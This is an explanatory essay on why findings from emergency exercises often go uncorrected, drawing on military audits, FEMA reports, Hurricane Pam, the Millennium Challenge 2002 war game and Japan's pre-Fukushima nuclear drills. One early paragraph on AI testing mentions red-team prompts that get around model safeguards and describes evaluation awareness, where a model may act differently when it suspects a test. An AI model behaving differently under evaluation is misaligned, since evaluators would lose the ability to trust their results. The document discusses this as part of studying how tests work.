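# Lessons observed but not learned in exercises, drills and AI safety tests

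## How an exercise finding is meant to become a change

An emergency exercise is a rehearsal for an event such as a flood, a reactor accident, a fire aboard a ship or a bombing. Armies, fire services, hospitals, power companies and governments all hold them. The British government, for example, rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016, before Covid-19. Participants practise what they would have to do, and organisers find out what would go wrong. Finding a fault is useful only if someone then repairs it, and organisations have a poor record of doing so. Disaster investigators often discover that an earlier exercise had exposed the same weakness and that somebody had written it down, but that it was still there when the disaster happened.

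Emergency planners distinguish a lesson observed from a lesson learned. A lesson observed (also called a "lesson identified") is a weakness that an exercise or incident has revealed and someone has recorded. A lesson learned is a recorded weakness that the organisation has corrected, with evidence that the correction works. In everyday usage "lesson learned" covers both, and agencies publish "lessons learned" once they have written them down, before anyone has changed anything. *Lessons We Don't Learn* (Donahue and Tuohy, 2006), a study of American emergency responders, calls the phrase a misnomer for that reason.

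### The kinds of exercise

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an emergency in stages to the officials who would manage it. They sit in a meeting room and talk through what they would decide, whom they would call and which plan they would use. Tabletops are cheap, and senior people will attend them. But nobody has to carry out the decisions, so a tabletop can't show whether, for example, the bus company would answer the phone. The incident managers who spoke to Donahue and Tuohy valued tabletops as practice in decision-making but thought them too unrealistic to test whether agencies can share resources and talk to each other.

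A live exercise puts people and equipment in the field. The American armed forces run elaborate ones at combat training centres such as Fort Irwin in California, where observers and electronic instruments record how each unit performs. Live exercises can reveal practical problems such as a flat battery or a locked gate, but they give practice only to the people on shift that day. They are also expensive, so organisers simplify procedures to fit the time and budget, announce the date beforehand, and let the emergency build gradually, although a real one might start at full scale.

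A drill is narrower. People repeat one procedure, such as leaving a building or starting a pump, until they can do it quickly and without mistakes. Because the correct result is known in advance, failure is easy to spot, but it is also easy to keep holding the drill out of habit.

A red team is a group of people who attack a plan or system to find its weaknesses. In a war game they play the enemy, and in computer security they try to break into the network. If the organisers let them, they can find failures that nobody thought to write into the scenario, because they choose their own moves.

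AI developers and government institutes run similar tests. An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, for example whether it could help someone build a weapon. An AI red team tries to make a model misbehave, often by writing prompts that get around its safeguards. The findings from either kind of test protect nobody until someone retrains the model, adds a safeguard or holds back the release. Developers call a result launch-blocking if it stops a release until they have resolved the problem. AI testers also face a difficulty that fire officers testing pumps do not. A model may recognize or suspect that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and this may lead it to behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

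### One finding, step by step

Suppose a fire service and a hospital hold a live evacuation exercise, and the crew in the basement loses radio contact with its commander.

Someone has to notice the problem, as when an evaluator sees the crew leader climb two flights of stairs to deliver a message in person. Straight after the exercise, the participants hold a hot debrief ("hotwash" in the US), a spoken review while memories are fresh, and the crew leader brings up the radios. If nobody writes the finding down, it is lost when that crew splits up.

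The next step is the after-action report, the written account of what an exercise or incident showed. According to *Military Training* (1995), by GAO (then the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programmes for Congress, a complete report in the American military's format sets out the exercise's objectives, limitations and main participants, then describes successes and problems with recommended actions. Once the radio failure is in the report, it is a lesson observed. The incident managers told Donahue and Tuohy that agencies strip detail from their reports because they fear blame. A remark that communications could have been better is of no use to the person who has to buy equipment.

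That person also needs to know why the radios failed, because thick concrete, a flat battery and the wrong channel need different fixes. Donahue and Tuohy describe learning as a chain of steps: identify the lesson, recognise its cause, devise a new way of working, practise it, and embed it so that it continues after the people who devised it leave. They found that analysis of causes is rare.

A corrective action is a specific change meant to remove the recorded weakness, such as fitting a signal repeater in the basement by 1 March and training every shift to use it. "Improve communications" is too vague to qualify, because nobody could tell whether it was finished.

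The action then needs an owner, meaning a named person or body with the duty, the authority and the money to complete it. These can easily be split between different people. The hospital's safety officer may have the duty to get a repeater but no budget for it, while the fire service has a budget but no authority to work on the hospital's ceilings. Tracking an action is a smaller job than owning it. Under the Tennessee Emergency Management Agency's *Corrective Action Program*, an exercise manager tracks corrective actions and reports on them until they are completed. A manager who only tracks the repeater can report every month that it is late without being able to get it installed.

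Eventually an electrician installs the repeater and someone marks the action complete. Many organisations stop there, and some stop once they have written the report. One responder admitted to Donahue and Tuohy that the hours spent on after-action reports give people the feeling of having learned. Other responders described agencies that adopted a new procedure, practised it too little, and returned to old habits as soon as an exercise put them under stress.

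The last step is the retest, a later exercise or test that checks whether the corrective action worked. Crews, preferably different ones on a night shift, try the radios in the basement again. If the commander hears them, the weakness counts as a lesson learned.

The US Army once acted on an exercise finding and had later results to compare. Its analysts studied friendly fire incidents, in which soldiers hit their own side, at its National Training Center from 1990 to 1993, and the Army drew up a corrective action plan. GAO reported that later exercises at the same centre produced over 50 per cent fewer such incidents, but it gave no counts and did not rule out other causes. Still, it could compare the same kind of exercise in the same place before and after the change, which few organisations can do.

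### Hurricane Pam

Much of New Orleans lies below sea level, behind levees. Hurricane Georges nearly struck it in 1998, and in August 2000 Louisiana officials asked FEMA, the Federal Emergency Management Agency, to pay for a plan to deal with a catastrophic storm. Money for the exercise came through in March 2004. With only weeks to prepare, the planners designed an exercise from which they would write the plan, reversing the usual order. They proposed 14 topics. FEMA thought that too costly, so the state cut six, including evacuation before landfall. Witnesses later told Senate investigators that other studies and plans already dealt with evacuation, while the days after landfall had received little attention. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate's report on Hurricane Katrina, gives the investigators' account.

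More than 300 people met from 16 to 23 July 2004 to plan for Hurricane Pam, a fictional storm that flooded New Orleans and killed over 60,000 people. The contractor, Innovative Emergency Management, gave a death toll of 61,290, while the Senate chapter gives 67,000. By 6 August, the contractor had turned the notes from the exercise into a 120-page draft plan.

After that the work slowed. FEMA postponed a follow-up session in September because it could not find $15,000 for travel, although by August 2005 it had committed more than $1.5 million to the project. The workshop on transport did not meet until late July 2005. Participants judged that planning for buses and people was less than 10 per cent done, and the city's emergency chief said he had buses but not enough qualified drivers. The participants wrote a timeline that called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be in place 50 hours before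 landfall, but it did not put any one body in charge of providing them. Officials later explained that the duty fell first on local government, then on the state, then on FEMA if the state asked. No level of government arranged the buses. Katrina came ashore on 29 August 2005, two days after the contractor delivered its draft transport plan.

State and local officials say Pam was useful. In *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), a hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Jesse St. Amant, the emergency director of Plaquemines Parish, called the exercise a success story. He said it led to an evacuation guide that the parish delivered to every home about a month before the storm. Sean Fontenot, the state's former planning chief, said Pam had brought operational staff together and laid the foundation of a plan. Madhu Beriwal, the contractor's president, estimated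 that about 75 per cent of Pam's ideas were used, based on a count she called non-scientific. One was the "lily-pad" method, in which rescuers set people down on the nearest dry ground and others take them on to medical staging areas.

These witnesses were judging their own work, and Pam had no formal evaluation. But the Senate's investigators, who harshly criticized every level of government, also concluded that Pam had improved the response. They called the lily-pad method half successful. Rescuers left many people on dry ground for days without food or water because there was no transport to take them further.

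### How often findings lapse

Nobody has established what share of exercise findings lead to corrections that work. The evidence is nearly all American and consists of audits of particular programmes and one well-known qualitative study.

From December 1993 to December 1994 GAO examined the lessons programmes of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps and of the Joint Staff, which handles lessons from exercises that the services hold together. Its auditors read the regulations and the entries in the databases, and interviewed programme managers, training-centre officials and the leaders of selected units. They concluded that units repeated many of the same mistakes in exercises and operations. Their figures show findings leaking away at several steps:

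- Marine Corps officials estimated that they had received fewer than half of the after-action reports on major exercises.
- One Air Force command collected five lessons from all the exercises and operations that its units carried out in 1991.
- An Air Force command with more than 4,000 lessons in its database received about one request a week from its units in 1994.
- The Navy left out of its database any lesson that resembled an earlier one, so the database could not show which problems kept coming back.

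Some faults had persisted for years. Joint Staff officials said that poor training on the military transport planning system had come up in almost every exercise since the early 1980s. After Operation Restore Hope, the American intervention in Somalia, an Air Force report observed that the lessons database already contained almost every problem encountered in the operation. "We end up paying again to achieve the same undesirable results," the report said.

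The Department of Defense accepted most of this and blamed limited resources. It argued, however, that the Air Force did not need to analyse trends because it acted on deficiencies as it identified them. GAO replied that this was not true of the lessons kept at the major commands. The audit is solid evidence that particular, serious faults persisted for years, but weaker evidence of how often faults persist. The auditors were looking for recurring problems, and a fault that a unit had fixed would have left much less for them to find.

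Donahue and Tuohy studied real disasters. They interviewed experienced responders informally, read government reports on large incidents of the previous two decades, and spent a day with a focus group of eleven senior incident managers, whose experience included the Oklahoma City bombing, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Katrina. When asked what went wrong every time, several of the eleven immediately said that command structures were unclear and in conflict. The group agreed that problems recurred in five areas: command, communications, planning, resource management and public relations. The reports described problems in the same areas. An Oklahoma City chief recalled believing that his service had learned from one major incident, then meeting the same problems in a second.

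The authors call the work exploratory. They used no formal coding and excluded reports on exercises, so their findings about exercises rest on eleven people. Also, a heading as broad as "communications" will probably appear in the report on any large disaster, so its recurrence proves less than the recurrence of one specific fault, such as the transport-planning system in the military audit.

The study also contains an exception, which shows that emergency services are not always slow to change. After the shooting at Columbine High School in 1999, American police changed their tactics for active gunmen within eighteen months, and every tactical team in the country updated its procedures. The focus group attributed this to frightened parents everywhere, a police department that admitted it had handled the shooting wrongly, and a network that carried the new procedure to every force. Firefighters,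 by contrast, got standby teams to rescue their own colleagues only after five years and many deaths, though many in the service already knew the teams were necessary.

The figures closest to a completion rate come from FEMA's national exercises, large simulations of attacks and disasters that involve senior officials. One of them, Top Officials 4, simulated the explosion of a radiological device and produced 54 corrective actions. *FEMA's Implementation of Recommendations from Top Officials 4* (2010), a report by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, found that planners had carried ten of the 54 into the 2009 national exercise. The other 44 had not necessarily lapsed. FEMA officials said that they preferred to vary the threat from year to year, that the 2009 exercise dealt with preventing terrorism rather than its aftermath, and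 that other agencies had held or planned their own radiological exercises.

But one of the ten asked agencies to "consider" using web conferences and chat rooms, and another asked them to review and align their meeting schedules. An agency could complete either without being any better prepared.

The same inspectors found out why corrective actions were left unfinished. Each department was supposed to name a contact person to oversee its actions, but some never did, and departments often didn't replace contacts who left. FEMA entered the actions into a shared database but had no power to make anyone carry them out. FEMA's managers conceded that running the exercises had received more emphasis than fixing the problems they revealed. The inspectors asked for binding reporting rules. FEMA preferred to work out a solution with the White House, such as a directive. The inspectors accepted this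 but kept the recommendation open until they could see the result.

Two years later, *FEMA's Management of Corrective Actions and Lessons Learned from National-Level Exercises* (2012), by the same inspectors, found that FEMA had no clear guidance for tracking the actions assigned to it, did not rank them by urgency, and was failing to complete and validate them. FEMA accepted all three of the inspectors' recommendations, one of which was to check completed actions through later exercises or real events. Fewer than 40 per cent of the corrective actions from national exercises were complete, according to *FEMA National Level Exercises Lessons Not Realized* (2012), a statement on the full report by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats. The inspectors' one-page summary gives no percentages. The exercises took place in 2007 and 2009, so FEMA had had at least three years to make the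 corrections. Because it was not validating them, not all of the completed ones count as lessons learned in the strict sense.

It was also hard to work out what share of corrective actions the federal government as a whole had completed. In a later audit, after Hurricane Sandy, GAO found that departments were responsible for carrying out their own corrective actions from national exercises and real disasters, and that neither DHS nor FEMA comprehensively collected information on whether they had.

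The process can fail before a lesson is even observed, when an agency keeps no record. A 2026 GAO audit gives an example from purchasing rather than exercises. GAO reviewed 44 federal contracts and agreements for artificial intelligence from September 2018 to February 2025. It found that the agencies it examined were not systematically collecting lessons from these purchases, according to FedScoop, a news site on government technology. GAO recommended that departments, including Defense, require their officials to gather such lessons and submit them to a shared repository. The agencies agreed.

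### What gets in the way

The most obvious obstacle is that nobody has the duty, authority and money to finish a corrective action that exists on paper. The buses in the Hurricane Pam exercise show how this can happen even when every official knows the order of responsibility. Mark Wallace, who helped design the exercise, told Senate investigators that it was less effective because key decision-makers did not attend. He thought the agencies could have reached binding agreements if the head of FEMA, the governor and the mayor had been in the room.

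Fear of embarrassment leads people to avoid exercises that might expose them, or to keep their mistakes out of the report. The managers who spoke to Donahue and Tuohy described evaluators who had a correct answer in mind, did not reveal it, and criticised participants for missing it. Public officials then announced a success, the public assumed that all was well, and the agencies did not get the money to fix the problems.

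A ritual drill is one that an organisation holds because a rule requires it, and whose result changes nothing. The incident managers complained that they had more exercises than they could use, each with too many goals, and asked for fewer, more focused ones.

Scripting means fixing the events or the outcome of an exercise in advance, so that some failures cannot occur. Every exercise needs a scenario, and some control is harmless. Pam's planners, for example, chose how strong the storm would be and had the water run over the levees without breaking them. Control does harm when it keeps what the exercise is supposed to test from failing, because the after-action report will record a strength that nobody has tested.

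## Millennium Challenge 2002: a war game restarted under new rules

In the summer of 2002 the American armed forces held a war game, Millennium Challenge 2002, in which the side playing the enemy sank a simulated aircraft carrier and many of the ships around it within minutes. The organisers restored the ships, then restricted the enemy commander more and more tightly until the American side won. The game is now the usual example of a scripted exercise. Anderson, who had served on the enemy side, and Dilegge write in *Six Rules for Wargaming* (2015) that they and other war-gaming teachers have used it for over a decade to show how not to run a war game.

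### What the game was for

U.S. Joint Forces Command, now disbanded, worked out how the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines should fight together in future. Congress had told it to hold an experiment on the kind of war the country might face after 2010. The command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* lists more than 13,500 service members at 25 locations and over two years of preparation. Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015) puts the cost at $250 million.

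The game ran from 24 July to 15 August and was set in 2007. Its main subject was a concept called rapid decisive operations, which was supposed to shorten a war from months to weeks. Several other ideas supported it. In "effects-based operations", a commander chooses attacks, diplomacy and economic pressure for their effect on the enemy's behaviour, not only for what they destroy. "Operational net assessment" combined intelligence from many agencies into a picture of the enemy as a set of connected systems, so that the staff could predict how the enemy would react. The other supporting ideas included a standing headquarters team of 55 people, ready to join any commander at short notice, and a shared computer network on which officers of every rank could follow the same discussion.

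Most of the fighting was simulated on computers. The command's head, General Buck Kernan, told reporters that it had joined 42 simulation programs the services had built separately (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). Real paratroopers, Marines, ships and aircraft acted out parts of the campaign at nine sites in the United States. The services were already fighting in Afghanistan and could spare the transport aircraft for only 36 hours.

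Army Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led the 350 people on the American side, Blue. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led the 90 people in the opposing force, Red, and played a rogue commander in a Gulf country resembling Iraq or Iran. Controllers under Gary Luck, a retired general, judged the results of each clash and could intervene.

Van Riper had reason to distrust the arrangement. In the command's game the year before, controllers told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander had never known where they were. The command then reported to Congress that the game had supported its concepts. According to Zenko, Van Riper complained and received a promise that the next game would be honest and free. Kernan repeated this promise in public just before that game began and said that the opposing force could win.

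### The attack

Blue began with the advantage of weapons that the Pentagon did not expect to field until well after 2007, such as a laser mounted in an aircraft. The controllers also placed its carrier group and first amphibious ships in the Gulf before play began. Van Riper had planned to resist their arrival with mines and missiles fired from merchant ships, but the controllers did not allow it. Starting in the Gulf spared Blue a fight on the way in, but it also left its ships close to Red's coast.

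Blue then issued an ultimatum of eight demands that expired on 27 July. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, a report he finished before the game ended, Van Riper (2002) explained why he struck first. Washington had recently announced that it would attack threats pre-emptively, and Blue had twice ignored his offers to talk, so he assumed the war would start when the ultimatum expired. Couriers carried his most sensitive orders, and control towers signalled to pilots with lights, which left Blue no radio traffic to intercept. On 26 July he rehearsed the attack over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft and saw no reaction from Blue. Early the next morning a second group of amphibious ships came through the strait.

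Red fired missiles from launchers on land, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, and sent in speedboats loaded with explosives. The salvo overwhelmed Aegis, the radar system that tracks incoming missiles and directs the ships' defences against them. Blue lost 19 ships by Zenko's count, including the carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. Bell said that Van Riper had "sunk my damn navy". Van Riper told Zenko that it took five or perhaps ten minutes.

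The missiles mattered far more than the speedboats that retellings tend to dwell on. Van Riper wrote in his report that the small boats, fishing fleet, pirates and mini-submarines had minimal effects. Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, describes the lesson as a vulnerability to "low-tech warfare", which fits the couriers and signal lamps better than a mass launch of anti-ship missiles.

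The two sides also scored the attack differently. Van Riper relied on a retired naval officer to judge the damage each hit would have done. The officer had 30 years in surface warfare and had run a unit that teaches crews damage control and firefighting. The controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that the controllers had worked backwards from the fewest ships Blue needed to carry on.

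### The new rules

Luck telephoned Kernan to say that Van Riper had "just slimed all of the ships". Kernan ordered the controllers to refloat them. He told Zenko that he didn't have much choice. Live troops were waiting at Fort Bragg, at Fort Irwin and off San Diego to practise forcing their way ashore, and without a fleet there was nothing for them to support. Bell's side applied what it had learned from the first attack and fought off the later ones.

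Restrictions on Red followed within days. Van Riper's report gives most of the dates:

- On 29 July the controllers changed the rules for night operations for the second time in two days. Blue could now start a fight at night and Red could not.
- The same day, the exercise director began sending orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. One message listed which air-defence units were to switch on their radars and absorb Blue's strikes. If the strikes failed, the controllers would turn the units off.
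- Van Riper asked to use chemical weapons if Blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director refused on 29 July, and his team got a second refusal on 1 August.
- On 5 August the controllers told Red to script a surrender on two of four disputed islands, because Blue could not gather enough force to take all four.
- Blue had been unable to find the Red commander since 1 August. From 5 August the controllers scripted his whereabouts each day, until a raid killed him on schedule on 9 August.

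Zenko adds that Red was forbidden to fire on the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. Van Riper protested to Kernan, who told him he was playing out of character. Six days into the game, Van Riper gave up command and stayed on as an adviser.

In his report, Van Riper accuses the controllers of working backwards from the conclusion they wanted when they designed most clashes, and says the result was fixed by 31 July. At a review on 1 August, Bell cited a planned special forces raid as a sign that operational net assessment, one of the concepts being tested, worked. According to Van Riper, the information behind the plan had come from a cell of controllers, and the staff connected it to the assessment database only afterwards. He concluded that the command could present the game as training, but not as a test.

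An e-mail in which he set out his complaints reached the *Army Times*, which published them in August.

### The command's reply

Kernan answered on 17 September, together with Major General Dean Cash, who had run the experiment for him. Kernan said that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise, in which troops practise methods they already have. In an experiment, the organisers create the conditions needed to test an idea, and the organisers of this one had many ideas to test in about three weeks. Kernan added that Van Riper had concentrated on his own force and didn't know about many of the constraints.

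The live troops were the tightest of these constraints. Kernan gave the example of chemical weapons. In a real war, if an enemy contaminated a landing zone, the Americans would wait for the weather to clear it or land somewhere else. In the game they had 36 hours of aircraft time and few training areas, so he told Red that it could not use chemical weapons during that period.

He also doubted that the opening attack had been realistic. The real amphibious ships had to train in narrow lanes close to the coast to keep clear of commercial shipping. When the command connected them to the simulation, the software moved the simulated fleet to match. This put ships that would normally have fought from beyond the horizon just off Red's shore at about the time Van Riper attacked. The ships' self-defence weapons had been modelled for the open sea and shot at civilian traffic in the crowded Gulf, so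 the controllers switched off that part of the simulation. The Navy complained bitterly to Kernan that it never fought in such a position.

Cash added that Van Riper had confused a red team with an opposing force. A red team, as Cash used the term, attacks a concept from the day somebody starts writing it down, while an opposing force gives Blue somebody to fight. He also said that the command had written a detailed character for the Red commander and that Van Riper had not kept to it. Kernan wished he had never used the words "free play", but he denied that anyone had decided the outcome beforehand.

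Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a naval history blog post, takes the command's side on most of this. The post argues that early Red victories followed by a reset are fairly common, and that a carrier in a real war can hide in a much larger area of sea than an exercise allows. It also repeats an analyst's allegation that Van Riper invented forces he did not have, but offers no evidence for it.

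### What the documents support

Van Riper was right that the exercise was scripted, and Kernan was wrong to deny it. The command conceded in its own final report, which Zenko quotes, that the controllers constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted" and that this guaranteed a Blue victory.

The evidence on the other side comes from *Fleet Battle Experiment Juliet* (Gallup, Schacher and Jensen, 2003), which evaluated the Navy's own trials inside the game and described the joint experiment as "nearly complete free-play". This is weak evidence about how the campaign ended, because the study was about how a naval staff writes its plans, and the phrase comes from an explanation of why the evaluators could not rerun events under the same conditions.

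The command's point about live troops is also sound. Van Riper himself recorded the explanation that Red's forces had to match live events. This justifies refloating the ships and probably the safe corridor for the landing, but not the surrender of the two islands. The controllers' reason for the surrender was that Blue was too weak to take the islands, but the game was meant to test whether Blue could win quickly.

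The reasons given for objecting to Van Riper's use of chemical weapons changed over time. On 29 July, the exercise director told him that using them would be out of character. On 1 August, the objection was that Blue's response would involve material too highly classified for the game. In September, Kernan cited aircraft time. Van Riper maintained that the character he had been given would certainly have used such weapons against an invasion, which contradicts Cash.

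The realism of the attack is harder to judge, but the 19 sunken ships are a poor forecast of what a real attack would do. Van Riper's report admits one fault in the simulation, which had left Blue unable to shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. When his naval expert recounted without the hits from those missiles, only one more ship survived, the cruiser *Antietam*. The recount does not settle the question, because a fleet stationed too close to shore with some of its defences switched off would also have been easier to hit from land and sea. On the other hand, Kernan admitted that he had not yet examined why the ships were lost, and the Naval Gazing post, which attributes the result to the faults, reports finding no such explanation in the final report.

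Blue's failure to see the attack coming is a firmer finding, because it doesn't depend on how well the software modelled a missile. Cash told reporters that he and his colleagues could watch both sides, saw Red's preparations, and wondered why Blue's staff had not noticed. Blue's staff were supposed to learn of them through operational net assessment. "Well, obviously, it failed," Cash said. Bell had sensed trouble from talking to other commanders, but his staff had not. The clues were available. According to an intelligence summary of 15 July that Van Riper quotes, Red's flights over water looked like practice for hitting an important American ship with many missiles at once.

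### How much scripting is legitimate

Restarting the game was reasonable. If it had ended after the attack, two years of preparation would have produced only four days of play, and thousands of troops would have missed their training. A restart also lets the losing side try again using what it has just learned, as Bell's side did.

Some scripting makes a test better. Gallup and colleagues complained that free play had prevented them from repeating an event under identical conditions. Simulation operators had to fight their ships as if in combat, and a ship could be lost through poor handling even if the staff's plan was sound. Evaluators might have been able to distinguish operator errors from flaws in the plan if they had run a fixed sequence of events several times. Kernan preferred to try out concepts in simulation for much the same reason, because you can stop and rerun a simulation when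 something goes wrong.

Organisers may also need to create a situation that would take too long to arise by itself. Kernan admitted that he had forced Blue into a risky raid because he wanted to see how fast the commanders could plan one when new intelligence arrived. He cared less about whether it succeeded. This was a fair way to test planning, though it would not have shown whether such raids work.

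Organisers can set much of an exercise in advance, provided nobody later counts a predetermined result as evidence. Van Riper came close to this rule in his report, which graded the restrictions by how much each would distort the assessment. He considered biased news coverage inside the game a minor problem and the accumulated scripting a very serious one. He accepted no conclusions about defence against ballistic missiles, because Blue had fired 67 more interceptors than would have existed even if the first batch had arrived a year early.

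According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002), Japan's navy lost several carriers in its own war game before the Battle of Midway in 1942, and the umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending the senior officers who had made the plan. American aircraft then sank four Japanese carriers in the battle. The umpires could have restored the carriers in the game and still told the planners that the plan had a weakness. Organisers of any scripted rehearsal face much the same choice, as did those who ran Japan's nuclear emergency drills before Fukushima.

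Senior American officials first told the press that the game had validated all 11 of its major concepts, a claim that a scripted victory could not support. In September, Kernan was more careful, saying that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward. He held back the other two, effects-based operations and operational net assessment, for more work.

### What became of the findings

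The 752-page final report records the defeat and explains that Red surprised Blue largely because Blue kept to familiar tactics. Jones points out that it rates the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful". The public could not read the report for about a decade. Van Riper gave six copies of his own report to the command's leaders and, according to Zenko, never heard back, although Kernan had told reporters that he wanted to go through it point by point. The Pentagon released a censored version of Van Riper's report in 2024, eleven years after Jones asked for it.

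Joint Forces Command had invented operational net assessment and could keep working on it, so it was the obvious body to address the concept's failure. It is unclear how far it corrected the fault. In OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail*, Van Riper is still asking the command to say publicly how the game had changed official thinking about effects-based operations.

Neither the Navy nor the command seems to have taken responsibility for the fleet's exposure to massed missiles. The Navy argued that the simulation had put its ships where they would never be. When a reporter objected that the Navy said it wanted to fight in crowded coastal waters, Cash replied that he saw the loss less as a Navy problem than as a problem with the command's concepts. Kernan could not answer another reporter's question about cruise missiles and said his staff would have to follow up. Neither Zenko nor Jones mentions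 a corrective action for the missile threat, anyone responsible for one, or a retest. The Navy may well have improved its missile defences since then for other reasons.

Gallup and colleagues delivered their evaluation to the Navy in April 2003, after the invasion of Iraq had begun. They organised its 647 pages around twelve initiatives that the Navy had chosen to try out. These included mine warfare and missile defence, but not defending a fleet against small boats.

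The Navy did later spend heavily on fighting close to shore. It built the Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast warship intended partly for use against swarms of boats. But it had announced that programme in November 2001, eight months before Van Riper's attack, so the idea did not come from the game. The Naval Gazing post calls the ship a debacle and argues that the Navy had overrated small boats, which helicopters with light missiles can destroy before the boats can fire back.

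The best-documented change is in Bell, the commander who lost the fleet. He told Zenko that the defeat had been a "eureka" moment. He was soon promoted to full general, and by his own estimate he set up at least 20 red teams in his later commands in Europe and Korea.

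## Japan's nuclear emergency drills before Fukushima

The scenarios in Japan's nuclear emergency drills stopped short of the events that would have overwhelmed the plans. The organisers therefore had no need to step in, unlike the controllers of Millennium Challenge, who changed the rules after the opposing force had exposed a weakness.

On 21 October 2010, Prime Minister Naoto Kan took part in Japan's annual national nuclear emergency drill. Photographs in *FY2010 Nuclear Energy Disaster Prevention Drill* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2010) show him receiving a draft declaration of a nuclear emergency, issuing it and holding a video conference. *Japan prime minister Naoto Kan participates in nuclear drill* (Nuclear Engineering International) reports that the drill simulated a failure of the water supply to one reactor at the Hamaoka power station, and describes Japan as unusual in drilling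 its highest officials every year.

Less than five months later, on 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami flooded its emergency generators. Three reactor cores melted, and about 150,000 people left their homes.

Two official inquiries followed. The National Diet, Japan's parliament, set up an independent commission (NAIIC), which published *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012). The government appointed an Investigation Committee, which produced an interim report in December 2011 and a final report in July 2012.

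### What the government and the operators practised

The national drills were a response to an accident in 1999, when workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura set off a nuclear chain reaction that killed two of them. Japan passed a law on nuclear emergencies the same year, and the national government then organised a large drill every year.

The Cabinet Secretariat's *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, a chapter of the government investigators' interim report, describes the official plan. The plant's manager would notify the authorities by fax, if possible within 15 minutes. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated power stations, would judge how serious the accident was and draft a declaration for the prime minister. Officials would then travel to an off-site centre, a building near the plant equipped for running the response. A vice-minister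 there would take over some of the prime minister's powers, and national and local officials would decide together whom to evacuate. The yearly drill's script included this handover of powers.

Local governments practised evacuating residents, but from fiscal 2000 to 2006 the evacuation area in the national drills extended only 1 to 3 kilometres from the plant.

About a week before the earthquake, staff at Fukushima Daiichi practised leaving the buildings. The government's investigators noted that, because of this practice, people knew the routes on the day and got out without major confusion. The staff had much less practice in handling a crippled reactor. NAIIC, the parliamentary inquiry, found that the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had not given emergency drills and training enough priority. TEPCO's severe-accident manuals were out of date, and diagrams for venting,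 the release of gas to lower the pressure around a reactor, were incomplete or missing.

### What they left out

The drills assumed that the containment vessel, the sealed structure around a reactor, would stay intact. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of the final report, records that members of an official working group admitted this to the investigators. If the vessel held, little radioactive material would escape, and hardly anyone outside the plant would have to evacuate. The official planning zone, with a radius of 8 to 10 kilometres, rested on the same assumption. Experts had calculated it from gases leaking slowly out of an intact vessel, without considering solid particles such as caesium or damage to several reactors at once.

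The preparations also omitted a long loss of power. According to the National Diet of Japan's commission, NISA told the operators that they need not consider a station blackout because it was improbable, then asked them to write the justification for ignoring it. TEPCO's manual for severe accidents assumed staff could still read the reactor's instruments. Staff had no workable procedure for a long blackout, so they had little to rehearse.

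Officials had already seen the need to prepare for an earthquake and a nuclear accident happening together. In 2007 an earthquake started a fire at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, and NISA drafted advice on how to do so. Other agencies and local governments criticised the draft. In October 2010, the month of Kan's drill, NISA decided to rely on the existing arrangements while it consulted the Cabinet Office, which coordinated disaster planning. On 8 March 2011, three days before the Fukushima accident, NISA asked the Cabinet Office to put the subject before the national disaster council. NISA says the Cabinet Office refused, while the Cabinet Office says it was short of time and suggested talking again when there was more detail. Cabinet Office officials expected NISA to take the lead on anything nuclear, but NISA needed other agencies to change their plans, so in effect nobody was responsible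 for the problem.

### What went wrong in March 2011

The off-site centre stood about 5 kilometres from the plant. The earthquake broke the fuel pump for its emergency generator, leaving the centre without electricity until about one in the morning. The video link that Kan had used in October failed, as did the government's dedicated lines. By noon the next day, officials at the centre could communicate only by satellite and had three working phones. The vice-minister who was to take charge got stuck in traffic and arrived by helicopter around midnight. Only one of the six nearby towns that should have sent staff did so. The others were dealing with the earthquake, the tsunami and the evacuation.

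The building also had no filters to keep out radioactive particles. Government inspectors had pointed out in February 2009 that several off-site centres lacked such protection. A NISA official later said that the inspectors had not explicitly asked for filters, that the concrete walls would help, and that any radioactive cloud would probably pass quickly. The cloud did not pass quickly, and on 15 March the staff abandoned the centre for the prefectural office. This suggests that a tougher drill would not have been enough, because NISA had the inspectors' finding in writing for two years and still fitted no filters.

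The handover of powers failed in a different way. NISA drafted the announcement and e-mailed it to the prime minister's office, but nobody raised the subject at the first emergency meeting, and the announcement was never made. Officials at the off-site centre asked repeatedly whether they had the powers, got no clear answer, and decided to act as if they did. They had rehearsed the handover every year, but the rehearsals were scripted, so they had not practised what to do if Tokyo failed to carry it out.

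Ministers and TEPCO executives decided the evacuation orders on the fifth floor of the prime minister's office, although under the manual this was the off-site centre's job. At 21:23 on 11 March the government ordered everyone within 3 kilometres of the plant to leave. By then, only 20 per cent of residents in the host town knew there had been an accident. The government extended the order to 10 kilometres at 5:44 the next morning, and later to 20. The centre had maps only of the area within 10 kilometres, so its staff could not tell local officials exactly where the 20-kilometre boundary ran. The government's investigators concluded that neither the evacuation plans nor the drills had allowed for a disaster of this size.

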